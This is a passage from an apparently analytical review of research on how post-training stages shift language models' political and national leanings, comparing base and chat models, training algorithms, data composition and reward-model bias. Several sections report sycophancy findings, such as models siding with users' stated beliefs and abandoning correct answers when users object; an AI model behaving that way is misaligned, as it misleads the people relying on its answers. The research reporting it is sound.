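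The second test relies on two families whose measurements are doubtful. Mistral's base model gave the answers A and B a combined probability of only 0.04%, and its chat model gave them 9% in English, so the score reflects a small share of what the model might have written. GLM's base model had preferences that varied far more between countries than those of the other base models, and post-training reduced this variation, whereas it increased it in every other family. Bladon and Bent suspect that the released "base" model had already been trained on some instruction data, and they exclude it from their claim that base models are close to neutral, but its shift still counts as one of the six. Without Mistral, the test on magnitudes gives a *p* of about 0.08, and without both families about 0.17.

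Yi is the exception only after a technical correction. The Yi chat model tends to open its answer with a bracket, as in "(A)", so the researchers had to supply the bracket before reading the probabilities. Without that step, Yi scored −0.22, which would have looked like a shift toward China, as in the other six models.

Saying that the Western chat models favour "the developer's side" also overstates the results. The test measures only how much a model favours China, so any move away from China counts as a move toward France or the United States. When the researchers measured favour toward France directly, Mistral's chat model scored −1.46 in English. The Western chat models disfavoured China most against Indonesia, Canada or Australia, and least against the United States. This looks more like a bias against powerful countries than a bias toward the developer's own.

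Among the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Its preference was much stronger against Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) than against Indonesia (+0.78). It was strongest in disputes over sovereignty (+4.95), but politically charged subjects scored no higher on average than routine ones such as trade and borders (both about +3.1). The preference carried over to invented countries, where Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible cut its score on the "more justifiably" question from 3.09 to 1.37, but did not remove the preference.

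The lean toward China nearly disappeared from Qwen's final answers when the researchers let the chat models explain themselves in a sentence or two before choosing. On a scale where +1 means always picking China and −1 means never picking it, Qwen's picks averaged +0.03. The model tended to choose option B and argue for whichever country that was, China or Indonesia. The probabilities at the moment of choosing still leaned toward China (+0.84). GLM went the other way, from −0.10 in forced choice to −2.47 after reasoning, so this Chinese model leaned fairly strongly against China. Bladon and Bent did not run the base models this way, so there is no free-text estimate of the shift from base to chat model.

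### The language of the prompt

Switching the prompts from English to Chinese made five of the seven chat models more favourable to China and the other two, Qwen and Baichuan, less favourable. But all seven base models also became more favourable to China, by between 0.06 and 0.81, and the chat models' average change was only 0.20 larger (*p* = 0.66). The paper's subtitle describes the bias as "amplified by the language of the prompt", but the results do not support this as a general rule.

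The most striking shift was in Mistral's score for favouring France when tested in French, which rose from −1.46 in the base model to +0.45 in the chat model. The combined probability of the answers A and B also rose, from 9% to about 60%, so the two scores cover very different shares of the model's possible answers. The sample includes only one French developer, so it can't show whether French-made models in general behave like this. In French, all four Chinese chat models were less favourable to China than their base models.

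The scenarios deliberately leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where Chinese developers have the most reason to control what a model writes. Other researchers have tested chat models on real disputes. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan and found that 15 took inconsistent stances in Chinese and English. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed all ten in both languages. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that more than 15% of the model's Simplified Chinese answers on international relations were anti-American, compared with under 1% of its English answers. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that a Korean and a Chinese model usually backed their own country in East Asian disputes, while a Japanese model was split over islands that Japan and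 Korea both claim. These studies show that a chat model's answers vary with the language used and the model's country of origin, but none of them tested base models, so they can't show which stage of training is responsible.

### Preferences between countries before post-training

Two other studies from 2026 make it hard to accept Bladon and Bent's title, which blames the people who run post-training rather than the pretraining data.

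Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, had models classify sentences whose wording determined the correct label. For example, if a country cannot support its funding claims when its partners ask for proof, the correct label is "not credible", whichever country it is. The researchers then swapped the country's name and recorded how the model's judgement changed. Base and instruction-tuned models both rated Western countries more favourably than countries of the Global South. Instruction tuning slightly reduced the effect of the name but did not reverse it, and neither did prompts in Chinese or Russian.

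The results may conflict because the two tests give models different amounts of evidence. Elbouanani and colleagues' sentences contain the evidence for the right label, and a model that has learned to follow instructions should attend more to that evidence and less to the name. Bladon and Bent's scenarios are meant to leave the verdict open, so a model has little besides the names to go on. Post-training could well make models fairer on the first task and more partisan on the second. But if base models already rate countries differently, their near-neutral scores on forced-choice questions do not show that they have no preferences. Bladon and Bent concede that post-training may have made an existing bias measurable rather than created it.

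The other study, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gave Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. State-coordinated text is also common in real training data. In one large public collection, 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Pretraining can therefore produce a national lean that survives post-training, even if it does not explain Qwen's.

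### Agreement with people in different countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares models' survey answers with those of people around the world. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. For each question, the paper compares the probability a model gives each answer with the share of people in a country who chose it. The similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions, so it is 1 when they match.

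Durmus and colleagues tested a chat model from Anthropic and found that its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. They also varied the amount of RLHF and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. They report this only in a footnote and did not analyse a base model in the main study.

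*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared base and chat models on 245 questions that pollsters had asked in all seven countries studied. The base Llama 2 model's answers were closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' by 2.5 percentage points, while Llama 2 Chat's were closer to Americans' by 3.5 points. The gap in favor of Americans also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordanians, and from 1.4 to 3.1 points relative to Chinese respondents. Chat models built on Mistral 7B showed similar trends. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to Americans, so the shift was toward a group of mostly Western countries rather than the United States in particular.

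Starling, a chat model whose reward model is public, did not pick up its reward model's ranking of countries. Ryan and colleagues had the reward model score 181 countries as answers to questions such as which country has the best flag, and its ranking closely matched Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). A reward model can affect a chat model only through the answers it scores during training. Starling's preferences among countries stayed close to those of its base model, probably because few training prompts asked about countries.

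Newer results are less consistent with a general move toward Western opinion. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) examined OLMo 2, whose developers released a model from each training stage. It found that post-training raised agreement with human answers on the World Values Survey but lowered it on two other opinion datasets. Whether post-training seems to bring a model closer to human opinion can therefore depend on the survey used.

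*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured how much answers vary within each country. The study gave models short descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and asked for each person's answers. The base model Llama 3.1 70B gave answers about 1.2 times as spread out as the real ones, for both Western and non-Western countries. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratio was 0.81 for Western countries and 0.43 for the rest, and later training stages hardly changed it. Some of the base model's extra spread may be noise. Still, a chat model can misrepresent Nigerians by giving nearly all of them the same answer, even if its answers don't move toward American opinion.

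### One direction or several

Chinese post-training does not seem to generally move models toward Chinese views. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American chat models a questionnaire on moral values and 19 World Values Survey items on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. Both groups of models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey items, this tendency was only about a tenth weaker in the Chinese models, and prompts in Chinese reduced it only slightly. The moral questionnaire is a poor test of nationality because even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents, a problem the World Values Survey items do not have.

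Instruction tuning can shift models' answers toward the United States even on questions of fact. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) used 11 languages other than English to ask models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age. In every family they compared, including the Chinese Qwen and GLM, the instruction-tuned models gave the American answer more often than the base models did. This is apparently because tuned models list several countries' answers to be helpful, usually including the American one, so the shift does not seem very political.

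Qwen 2.5 7B moved left on American policy questions in the comparison on US voter surveys, and toward China in disputes between countries. A single left–right scale cannot describe both shifts. Instruction tuning also shifts values that are not obviously political. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that it made Llama and Qwen more willing to put personal preferences above cultural norms, and DeepSeek and Mistral less willing.

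The leftward shift on domestic questions is so far the most regular of these effects, but it should not be generalized to all political subjects. A developer's nationality does not reliably predict how a model will shift either. Haslett and colleagues note that the Chinese government requires the country's developers to build socialist values into their models, which might help explain Qwen's shift, but Yi, from the Chinese developer 01.AI, moved slightly away from China. Bladon and Bent could not tell whether any of the seven developers intended these shifts or whether they were side effects of training for something else, such as helpfulness.

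## Training runs that separate supervised fine-tuning from preference optimisation

Comparing a base model with its chat version measures the combined effect of every post-training step. If the chat model is further left, the cause could be the example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the preference data, or the algorithm that learns from that data. To separate these effects, researchers have to train a model themselves and question it during training, as Bhatia and colleagues did.

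### Questioning a model during training

The researchers started from four base models: Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion. They took prompts from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries, and had GPT-4o rephrase them as questions. They then grouped the questions by subject and kept 11 subjects on which people's values clearly differ, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They drew 50 questions from each subject, 550 in all.

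They then fine-tuned the base models on WildChat or Alpaca and saved a checkpoint, or copy of the model, every few hundred steps. Each checkpoint answered the questions, and GPT-4o labelled the answers supportive, neutral or opposing. As a check, Gemini 2.5 Pro also labelled 25,000 answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's 93% of the time.

The study uses two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability over a training stage. Drift time measures how early the change came:

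$$\text{drift time}=\frac{\text{steps until the stance's probability nears its peak or low point}}{\text{total steps in the stage}}$$

"Near" means within the 95% confidence interval of the peak or low point. A magnitude of 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09 means that a stance became 38 percentage points more common and most of the change came in the first tenth of training.

Neither measure is a left–right score, because support for immigration or climate action is usually left-wing, while support for the death penalty is usually right-wing.

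### What supervised fine-tuning changed

Those two figures are the actual results for Llama-3-3B's neutral answers on immigration when the researchers trained it on WildChat. The run took about 6,000 steps with a checkpoint every 500, so the change had happened by roughly the first checkpoint, possibly sooner. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, neutral answers barely changed (0.01) and supportive answers rose by 0.15.

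Both results reflect the training data. Bhatia and colleagues searched the two datasets for examples similar to their questions and classified those too. In WildChat, 72% were neutral. Of 500 neutral examples they examined more closely, 62% were refusals and the rest were balanced discussions. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined such questions, and the new model learned to do the same. In Alpaca, 67% of the examples were supportive.

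Alpaca probably did not move the model left in general. The researchers suggest that synthetic datasets like it tend to be agreeable whatever the subject. An agreeable model would look left-wing on immigration and right-wing on the death penalty. OLMo 2's SFT data does lean left, with about 12 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, according to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, although over 98% of the documents are neutral. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* found no significant correlation between an OLMo model's leanings on Supreme Court cases and the stances in its post-training data, but fewer than half of the cases had any relevant documents in that data.

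Part of the change during SFT may come from the model learning to answer at all. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares short answers from 105 models, gives this caveat to its finding that SFT does most to make different models' answers alike. In Bhatia and colleagues' study, an incoherent reply would probably count as neutral, so learning to answer would mainly reduce neutral answers. But because the changes in supportive, neutral and opposing answers must sum to zero, Alpaca's gain in supportive answers came almost entirely from a fall of about 0.16 in opposing answers. Learning to answer therefore can't be the whole explanation.

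SFT also accounts for much of the change in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it in OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage. In one test, users describe their background and beliefs, some of them political, and ask which of two positions the model supports. After SFT, the models took the user's side 80% to 92% of the time. On every test, the sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference optimisation.

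That comparison overstates SFT's effect, because the base models already sided with the user about 72% of the time. In OLMo 3, SFT added 8 points to this score, preference optimisation added 2, and a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers added 12. In the other two models, SFT added the most.

### Why ordinary preference data changed less

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on about 61,000 pairs from each of two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO. Like DPO, SimPO learns directly from pairs of answers, but it does not measure them against the starting model. It trains the model until the chosen answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by a fixed margin, and has little effect on a pair once the pair reaches that margin.

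The researchers conclude that preference optimisation caused "minimal to no value drift". They attribute this to a small *value gap* in the data, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers usually take similar stances and differ in length, tone or style. All three algorithms learn from the difference between the two answers, PPO through its reward model. If both answers favour more immigration and the chosen one is simply clearer, the pair trains the model to write more clearly but does not push it towards a different stance.

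Some changes in their own UltraFeedback results are hard to call minimal. Each cell shows the change in supportive, neutral and opposing answers, in that order.

| Algorithm | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05, −0.05, +0.01 | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.20, −0.18, −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07, −0.13, +0.06 | +0.02, −0.12, +0.10 | +0.01, −0.10, +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.18, −0.17, −0.01 | +0.27, −0.24, −0.03 |

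SimPO increased the model's support for climate action by 0.27, equivalent to 13 or 14 of the 50 climate questions going from entirely neutral answers to entirely supportive ones. The paper presents Alpaca's shift of 0.15 on immigration as an example of SFT's strong influence, and SimPO's shift is nearly twice as large. Preference optimisation changed the model less than WildChat did, but not negligibly.

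Neutral answers became rarer in all nine cases. With PPO and SimPO, the model mostly moved toward support, the left-wing position on all three topics. With DPO, it moved toward opposing immigration and climate action. The table leaves out the death penalty, where support is the right-wing position, so it cannot show whether PPO and SimPO made the model more left-wing or just more agreeable.

SFT also had more opportunity to change the model. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 40 times higher in SFT than in PPO and SimPO. These settings are fairly normal, so the result is a reasonable guide to common practice, but it does not show that preference optimisation is inherently weaker.

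Preference pairs can have a large effect even when the two answers in each pair differ only slightly. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo 3 7B gave up a correct answer when the user objected. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although the researchers found no clear examples of this behaviour in the preference data. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the chosen answer and a small one the rejected answer, and the large model gives in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels.

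DPO had apparently learned from a difference between the two Qwen models that was too faint to see in any single pair. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did. Blank and colleagues did not test political opinions, but if the models that write the chosen answers lean further left than those that write the rejected ones, DPO might transfer some of that lean even through pairs about cooking or code. Classifying the stance of each pair, as Bhatia and colleagues did, would not detect this.

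### Pairs that differ in values

Bhatia and colleagues made their own preference data to see how the algorithms respond to a clear signal. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two datasets and had another Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. They made the supporting answer the preferred one in some training runs and the opposing answer in others.

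The table gives the results for Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat. The first figure in each cell is the rise in supportive answers when those were the preferred answers in training. The second is the rise in opposing answers when those were preferred.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.01, +0.01 | +0.84, +0.90 | +0.43, 0.00 |
| Immigration | 0.00, +0.08 | +0.53, +0.46 | +0.15, +0.02 |
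| Climate action | +0.05, +0.04 | +0.44, +0.57 | +0.24, +0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00, +0.14 | +0.30, +0.81 | −0.01, −0.01 |

DPO can override what a model learned in SFT. The researchers describe DPO as amplifying stances the model already favours and only partly instilling others. That description loosely fits the immigration results, but on abortion and climate action DPO moved the model further toward opposition than toward support.

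SimPO raised support for abortion, immigration and climate action but produced almost no opposition to them. The model was therefore easier to push left than right on these topics, possibly because it rarely gave opposing answers to begin with.

PPO produced little change, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to its penalty for drifting from the starting model. They found that a smaller penalty allowed larger changes. However, DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two algorithms, so the differences among the three may partly reflect how strongly each one trained the model.

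PPO can also change a model's earlier stances. In models first trained on Alpaca, PPO cut supportive answers on climate action by 0.41 when training rewarded opposition. The paper reports identical drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen-3-4B here, so at least one set must be wrong. The figures contradict the general claim that PPO leaves values largely as SFT set them, whichever model they belong to.

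### Undoing an earlier lean

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the political mix of the training data at every stage. They took 200 OpinionQA questions on which Democrats and Republicans most often choose different answers, and used paraphrases of some of them to build 11 training sets, with the share of Democratic answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. After SFT on these sets, some versions of Llama 3.1 8B gave almost entirely Republican answers and others almost entirely Democratic ones, with the rest in between. The researchers then trained each version further on a new mix.

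A second round of SFT erased the effect of the first. Training on a mix with 40% to 60% Democratic answers brought the model back to the middle, whatever its starting lean. DPO preserved much more of the earlier lean. Models trained on a balanced mix stayed close to where they had started, and undoing an extreme lean took a clear majority of answers from the other party.

The objectives of the two methods suggest why. SFT does best by reproducing the proportions in its data, so a balanced set pulls any model toward an even split. DPO's optimum is the starting model reweighted by reward. If half of the pairs prefer each party's answer, the two rewards are equal and the model has no reason to move. More generally, if a share *q* of the pairs prefers the Republican answer, then at the optimum

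$$\text{new Republican odds}=\text{starting odds}\times\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model initially gives the Republican answer 1% of the time, and β is 0.1, the value Bhatia and colleagues used for DPO. The Republican answer must then be the preferred one in about 61% of the pairs to bring the model to an even split. Real training may stop short of the optimum and so require a higher percentage. This also helps explain why ordinary preference data, which rarely favours one side consistently, often leaves a lean from SFT in place.

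All the training sequences Liu and colleagues tried also exaggerated the mix of answers in the training data on questions that the training covered. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would side with Democrats more than 70% of the time. SFT alone did this, so RLHF is not the only method that can turn a majority view into near-unanimity. The exaggeration was weakest when training ended with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same question and rewards the better ones. It also shrank when the models reasoned before answering.

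### Political bias in reward models

In RLHF, the reward model could be a separate source of political bias. If it scores left-wing answers higher, training will push the language model left, whether or not the human raters intended this.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic in a similar style. All three reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the gap was widest in the largest model.

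Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia base model and four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to draw out false answers, and simple everyday facts. Before training, they removed examples with political content, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones.

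The lean varied by topic. Both the ordinary and the truth-trained reward models scored left-leaning statements higher on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning statements higher on taxes. The truth-trained models also scored right-leaning statements higher on the death penalty.

Style may explain some of this. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negative words, for example, a reward model could confuse the two. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a much simpler model that learns only from short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the everyday facts but not on the other three datasets, so style probably explains only part of the result. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements more persuasively. The researchers leave the cause open, and their result does not show that left-wing positions are more often true.

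The lean could also come from pretraining, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma scored answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships.

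When the researchers trained their own reward models on the two families with identical preference data, the gap at first only narrowed. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to largely remove it, and even that many did not bring Qwen-based reward models into line with the other two. These results show that the people who rate answers are not the only source of a reward model's values. They cannot settle where the lean in Fulay and colleagues' study came from, because the differences are not left–right ones.

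Reward models look less clearly left-wing in another test. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven of them score the possible answers to 493 OpinionQA questions, converted the scores to probabilities and compared these with the answers of American demographic groups. The reward models best matched people from the South who had less formal education, whereas OpenAI's feedback-trained language models came closest to liberals with college degrees. Two of the seven, UltraRM and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, were also among the three that favoured left-leaning statements in Fulay and colleagues' test.

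Both results can be correct. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, converting the scores to probabilities produces a fairly even spread, which will tend to resemble groups whose members disagree. The seven models ranked supporters of different parties in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83), so they seem to share some political pattern, but resemblance to a group doesn't reliably show whether that pattern is left-wing.

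None of these three studies used the reward models to train a chat model, so the size of the effect on a chatbot is unknown and may be smaller than the reward scores suggest. Starling did not acquire its reward model's ranking of countries, and a political lean might likewise fail to transfer if few training prompts are about politics.

### "RLHF made it left-wing"

RLHF does not explain the left-wing politics of every chatbot, although people often say it does. *The Neutral Mask* points out that Llama 3.1's post-training used no reinforcement learning at any stage. Yet the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B was to the left of its base model on the scale of American voters. Supervised fine-tuning or a direct preference-optimisation method such as DPO must have produced that shift.

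The phrase may also be shorthand for the idea that the aims of post-training are themselves left-wing. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) defends a version of this idea, arguing that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless commits it to principles that correlate strongly with left-wing ones. If so, training on HH-RLHF, whose pairs reward helpfulness and harmlessness, should move a model left. Bhatia and colleagues found that Llama-3-3B's answers on abortion stayed about the same after this training, whichever algorithm they used. The result is only weak evidence against the argument because it comes from one small model that had already learned to avoid the subject, but testing the argument requires experiments of this kind.

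It is safer to say that post-training moved a model left than to name the stage responsible, and that description fits most of the pairs of base and chat models that researchers have compared on American politics. To identify the stage, researchers need the versions of the model saved between stages. OLMo's and Tülu's developers publish these, but the companies behind the most widely used chatbots generally do not, so outsiders cannot tell how much of ChatGPT's lean, for instance, came from RLHF.

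## Whether the political lean exists before post-training

Even if we knew which stage of post-training shifted a model's answers, we still wouldn't know how much the model leaned politically before that stage. Post-training may create a lean in a base model that had none, or amplify a weak one from pretraining. The base model may also already have the whole lean, with post-training only making it visible by teaching the model to answer questions.

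A simple formula shows how these accounts differ:

$$L_{\text{chat}} = a + b\,L_{\text{base}}$$

Here *L* is a model's lean after correction for random answers, with negative values for the left. The term *a* is the shift that post-training adds to any model's lean, and *b* is the factor by which it multiplies the existing lean. If post-training creates the lean, *a* is negative. If it amplifies the lean, *b* is greater than 1, and if it only reveals the lean, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. One pair of models is not enough to distinguish creation from amplification. For example, a base model at −0.1 and a chat model at −0.4 fit both *a* = −0.3 with *b* = 1 and *a* = 0 with *b* = 4.

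It helps to compare several base models with different leans. The closest test so far is Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison, which placed models on the scale of American voters. Three base models with different leans became chat models with almost the same lean on the 2022 survey. That suggests a *b* close to zero and a strongly negative *a*, which favours the view that post-training creates the lean. But three pairs are very few, and each developer used its own post-training. The two base models that scored near the middle may also have had a lean that was concealed by a tendency to answer "Support" to everything.

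### Political content in the training data

If the lean exists before post-training, it probably comes from the text the base model was trained on. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues measured how political that text is. They drew random samples from the training data of OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, whose datasets are public and do not overlap. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text, and had two language models label each remaining document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

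| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, most of pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
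| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data contains less political text than the pretraining data, but that text is much more one-sided.

These ratios depend on error-prone labels. On a test set of news articles, the two models together missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones, so the true ratios could be higher. They also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as partisan. Most neutral documents in a web collection have nothing to do with politics and should be easier to recognise, but neutral documents make up at least 93% of every dataset, so even a small error rate among them could account for a good share of the documents in the table.

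Ceron and colleagues therefore checked the imbalance against the documents' web addresses, which three of the pretraining datasets include. Among the partisan documents from well-known American news outlets, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets. This supports the direction of the imbalance but is weak evidence of its size. The list had 74 outlets on the left and 20 on the right, so the left-leaning share would have been 79% even if every outlet had contributed the same number of documents.

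For the older OLMo 2, the paper breaks down the policy stances in the training data by subject. Civil rights, gender equality and the protection of minorities made up 58% of the stances in the SFT data, compared with 28% in the main pretraining dataset. On these subjects, 1,466 SFT documents took the liberal side and 43 opposed it. On free markets, the SFT data was slightly less left-wing than the pretraining data, with 71% of stances opposed to them compared with 76%.

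Many of these SFT documents are probably answers in which an assistant objects to a stereotype or declines to insult a group. In OLMo 3's SFT data, several of the most common topics among the partisan documents are marked by words such as "harmful", "respect" and "inclusive". A developer who only wanted a polite assistant could therefore produce a dataset that a classifier labels left-wing. Training on such data might well move a model left on social questions, but there is little reason to expect it to move the model left on taxes.

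### Stances before and after post-training

Ceron and colleagues compared the data with the models using 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. Each statement bears on at least one of eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration. They wrote each statement in six versions, including a negation and a reversal, combined each version with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled every prompt 30 times. This produced 2,160 answers per statement, which they averaged into a stance between −1 (always opposed) and 1 (always in favour).

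OLMo 3's base model already leaned left. On all eight issues it leaned the same way as the later checkpoints, though its stance was usually weaker and, on two issues, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The base model tended to support left-wing policies and oppose right-wing ones, so a habit of agreeing with statements cannot explain the result.

This is good evidence that post-training did not create the lean from scratch, at least for OLMo 3. It is less clear whether post-training amplified the lean or revealed it. The base model followed instructions poorly, and any random answers it gave would pull its average toward zero, so its true lean may have been as strong as the chat model's. The training data makes amplification more plausible, because the SFT data was significantly more one-sided than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and the DPO data was on three.

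Base models scored near the centre on both Rozado's political orientation tests and Faulborn and colleagues' statements. The results are compatible because a weak lean is easier to detect with thousands of answers to each statement.

Ceron and colleagues also scored the documents on the eight issues:

$$\text{stance of the data}=\frac{\text{supporting documents}-\text{opposing documents}}{\text{supporting documents}+\text{opposing documents}}$$

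In OLMo 2's main pretraining dataset, 1,427 documents supported a larger welfare state and 438 opposed it, for a stance of 0.53. The OLMo 3 base model's stances correlate with those of its two pretraining datasets at *r* = 0.91 and 0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model's stances correlate with those of the SFT data at 0.96.

These correlations are weak evidence that the model picked up its opinions issue by issue. Each is based on only eight issues, and the 95% confidence interval for 0.91 runs from 0.59 to 0.98. The left usually supports four of the eight policies and opposes the other four, so any left-leaning model or dataset will have mostly positive stances on the first four and mostly negative ones on the rest. A hypothetical model that took the left-wing side equally strongly on every issue would have a correlation of 0.93 with the counts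 for OLMo 2's main pretraining dataset. The high correlations therefore add little to the finding that both the data and the models lean left.

The amount of left-leaning text does not predict a model's lean very well either. The Pile has the highest ratio of left-leaning text of the four pretraining datasets, but Pythia, the model trained on it, had no clear stance on four issues and slightly favoured restricting migration. Pythia's many invalid answers may fully explain this. It is also the only one of the three base models whose correlation with its data was not significant (0.66).

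Ceron and colleagues stress that their correlations do not show causation, and that only OLMo offers data and checkpoints from every training stage. Waight and colleagues did show causation for one subject. Extra pretraining on Chinese state media made a model's answers about China's leaders more favourable, even after ordinary post-training. No comparable experiment has tested how the left–right lean of a whole pretraining dataset affects a model's answers.

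*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* also suggests that the lean begins in pretraining. Its researchers asked eight chat models about 32 US Supreme Court cases and searched five large pretraining datasets for documents on the same disputes. For a case on lethal injection, they found 206 documents in Dolma, the dataset used to train the first OLMo models. Llama 3 70B rated how far each document supported the Court's ruling. The chat models' answers followed the stances in the pretraining data, but not the opinions of the American public.

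If pretraining text still predicts the answers of finished chat models, post-training has not replaced the existing lean with a new one, which is evidence against the idea that post-training creates the lean. However, only the two OLMo models were trained on exactly the data that the researchers searched. For most of the other models, the researchers searched similar public datasets instead, so the match between text and answers may only show that models agree with web text in general.

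For disputes between countries, the evidence better fits the view that post-training creates the lean. Bladon and Bent hold this view, and their best example is Qwen 2.5 7B, which went from almost no preference to a strong one for China. The origin of a lean may therefore differ by subject.

### How well models predict the parties' own words

Lerner and Yvon measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text, on party manifestos and parliamentary speeches instead of asking survey questions. They tested base and chat versions of five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

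They ranked five party families by how well each model predicted the text of their manifestos in ten languages, with 4 points for first place and 0 for last. A model that treated all parties alike would give each family an average of 2 points.

| Party family | Llama 3.1 70B, base | Llama 3.1 70B, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Social democratic | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Liberal | 1.8 | 1.7 |
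| Conservative | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Post-training hardly changed the ranking of parties by perplexity. On speeches from the European Parliament, the parties' scores in the base and chat versions of the Qwen and Llama models correlated at 0.99. Lerner and Yvon conclude that political fairness, measured this way, comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning barely affects it.

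That may be true of fairness in predicting text, but it is weak evidence about stated opinions. Some speeches are harder for any model to predict, perhaps because they contain rarer words or more names, and this alone would produce a high correlation between a base model and its chat version. The models also seem to predict large mainstream parties best, which is not really a left–right pattern. They predicted conservatives better than socialists, and in the European Parliament they predicted the main centre-right group about as well as the social democrats.

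### Political directions inside a model

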